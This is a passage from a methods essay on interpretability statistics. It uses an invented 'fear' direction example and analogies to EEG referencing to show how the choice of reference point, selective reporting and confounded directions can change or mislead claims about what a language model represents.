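Researchers should keep d fixed during the second step. If they also rebuild d from each comparison set, even the difference between two conditions can change. Rebuilding d is a useful test too, but its results belong in a separate table.

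### An invented example

Suppose researchers have a "fear" direction for a language model and apply it to messages that people send to a medical chatbot. The raw scores average 12 for 100 messages about urgent symptoms and 10 for 100 about mild ones. General web text averages 8. The researchers' matched set, 100 unemotional textbook passages about the same symptoms, averages 13.

| Reference point | Urgent | Mild | Urgent minus mild |
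|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Mean of web text | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of textbook passages | −1 | −3 | 2 |

If a positive score counts as fear, the claim that the model represents fear in urgent messages holds for the first two reference points and reverses for the third. The claim that urgent messages score higher than mild ones holds for all three. The ratio of urgent to mild scores is 1.2 for the first reference point, 2 for the second and 1/3 for the third.

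The report should also include the reference's sampling error. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 3, the average score of 100 texts has a standard error of 0.3, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.42. The gap of 2 between urgent and mild messages is 4.7 standard errors from zero. The gap of −1 between urgent messages and textbook passages is only 2.4 standard errors from zero, so the reversal is less certain.

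Dividing the difference of 2 by the standard deviation also helps. The result, 0.67, doesn't depend on the reference point or on how large a model's activations are, so readers can compare it across models.

### Rewriting the claim

The table doesn't support the claim "The model represents fear here". The researchers can instead write that activity along this direction is above its average over the web sample. They should add that it is below its average over the textbook passages.

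The new sentence refers to a direction instead of fear, because the table can't show that the direction means fear. Showing that would require separate evidence, such as steering experiments or tests on other texts. The new sentence also replaces "represents" with the quantity the researchers measured and includes what they compared it with.

Long qualifications tend to disappear from titles, figures and abstracts. The COBIDAS advice about "vertex N100" suggests including the comparison in the name instead. An axis label such as "fear-direction score relative to web text" is clumsy, but it makes readers less likely to mistake a negative value for the absence of fear.

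### Choosing the reference after seeing the results

Trying several references gives researchers several chances to find the result they want. If three independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% (1 − 0.95³). Scores from the same activations are correlated, so the actual chance would be lower, but usually still above 5%.

EEG researchers sometimes prefer a reference because it gives a larger response. One study in the collection edited by Bringas Vega and colleagues compared references by the size of two brain responses, which were largest with linked mastoids. Liang and colleagues favoured the mastoid opposite a cochlear implant partly because it gave a larger early response to sound. A larger response can be easier to detect, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. In the three-electrode example, the mastoid reference doubled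 the true frontal effect.

Researchers can guard against bias by choosing the main reference in advance, giving the reason for it, and reporting the results for the others whatever they show. Niso, Krol and colleagues (2022), in a review of good practice in EEG and related methods, recommend preregistration, a public plan made before the analysis, for the same purpose. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* gives a reason for each of the three references it compares. Two sites near the mastoids had given cleaner signals in earlier work, the average cancels shared noise, and the vertex was convenient.

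Preregistration is harder to enforce with a public language model, because anyone can compute the scores before writing the plan. A better check is to choose the direction, layer and reference on half of the texts and report scores on the other half, so that the same data isn't used for both choosing and testing. Pernet and colleagues warn about this circularity in EEG, where researchers sometimes pick the electrodes at which two conditions differ most and then test the difference there.

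Someone else could choose the references. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes this for studies that run many alternative analyses of the same data. For the fear claim, a critic would be a good person to pick the matched texts.

However, a finding shouldn't be judged by how many references support it. In *Multicurious*, a guide to such studies, Short et al. (2026) advise checking whether the alternatives are defensible and equivalent. The three reference points in the table are defensible but not equivalent, so reporting that "two out of three references agree" would combine answers to three different questions.

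### When references agree for the wrong reason

A result can survive every reference because all the analyses share a mistake. In the invented example, they share the direction d. Suppose that d is actually a mixture, with a weight of 0.6 on fear and 0.8 on medical vocabulary, and that the averages are as follows:

| Texts | Fear | Medical vocabulary | Score along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 4 | 12 | 12 |
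| Mild messages | 4 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Web text | 2 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Textbook passages | 1 | 15.5 | 13 |

Urgent and mild messages contain the same amount of fear, and their scores differ only because urgent messages use more medical words. So the claim that held for every reference is wrong as a claim about fear. The claim that reversed when the reference changed was closer to the truth, because urgent messages contain more fear than either web text or the textbook passages. The reworded claim about activity along the direction is correct either way.

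Rebuilding the direction might reveal the problem, but changing the zero point again wouldn't. Suppose the researchers subtract the average textbook passage, (1, 15.5), from the average of frightened letters from other patients, (4, 12). The new direction is (3, −3.5), or (0.65, −0.76) after scaling to length 1. Urgent messages score 1.9 lower than mild ones along this direction. The change of sign shows that the finding depends on how the researchers built the direction, although the new one isn't pure fear either, because medical words lower a text's score.

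Shared tokens can also cause false agreement. A massive activation on the first token can create a difference between groups of texts of unequal length that no choice of c removes. This may have happened with the Qwen emotion vectors. Researchers should therefore also vary the assumptions the references share, for example by leaving out the first token or using texts of equal length.

### Questions that have a right reference

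For some questions, one reference is better than the others. *Setting the EEG reference*, from the documentation for the analysis program MNE-Python, strongly recommends the average reference for locating sources in the brain. With a single reference electrode, any error in the head model at that electrode would spread to every channel.

Several questions about networks specify their own reference point:

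| Question | Reference point |
|---|---|
| What does the next layer receive, if it starts with RMSNorm? | The zero vector |
| Is this SAE feature active? | The feature's own threshold |
| What did fine-tuning change? | The original model's activation on the same token |
| What did changing one word do? | The activation on the text before the change |
| Is this prompt unusual for a deployed system? | The average over ordinary prompts to that system |
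| Does this result match an earlier paper's? | The earlier paper's reference point |

In the first two rows, the reference comes from the network's or the SAE's computation, so another choice would give a wrong answer. In the next two, it follows from the change under study. In the last two, it depends on the particular system or paper, so the right reference for one may be wrong for another.

The question "Does the model represent fear here?" doesn't specify which reference to use. A clinic that wants to answer the most frightened patients first should compare each message with other patients' messages. A researcher who wants to know whether the model separates fear from illness should compare the messages with unemotional texts about the same symptoms.
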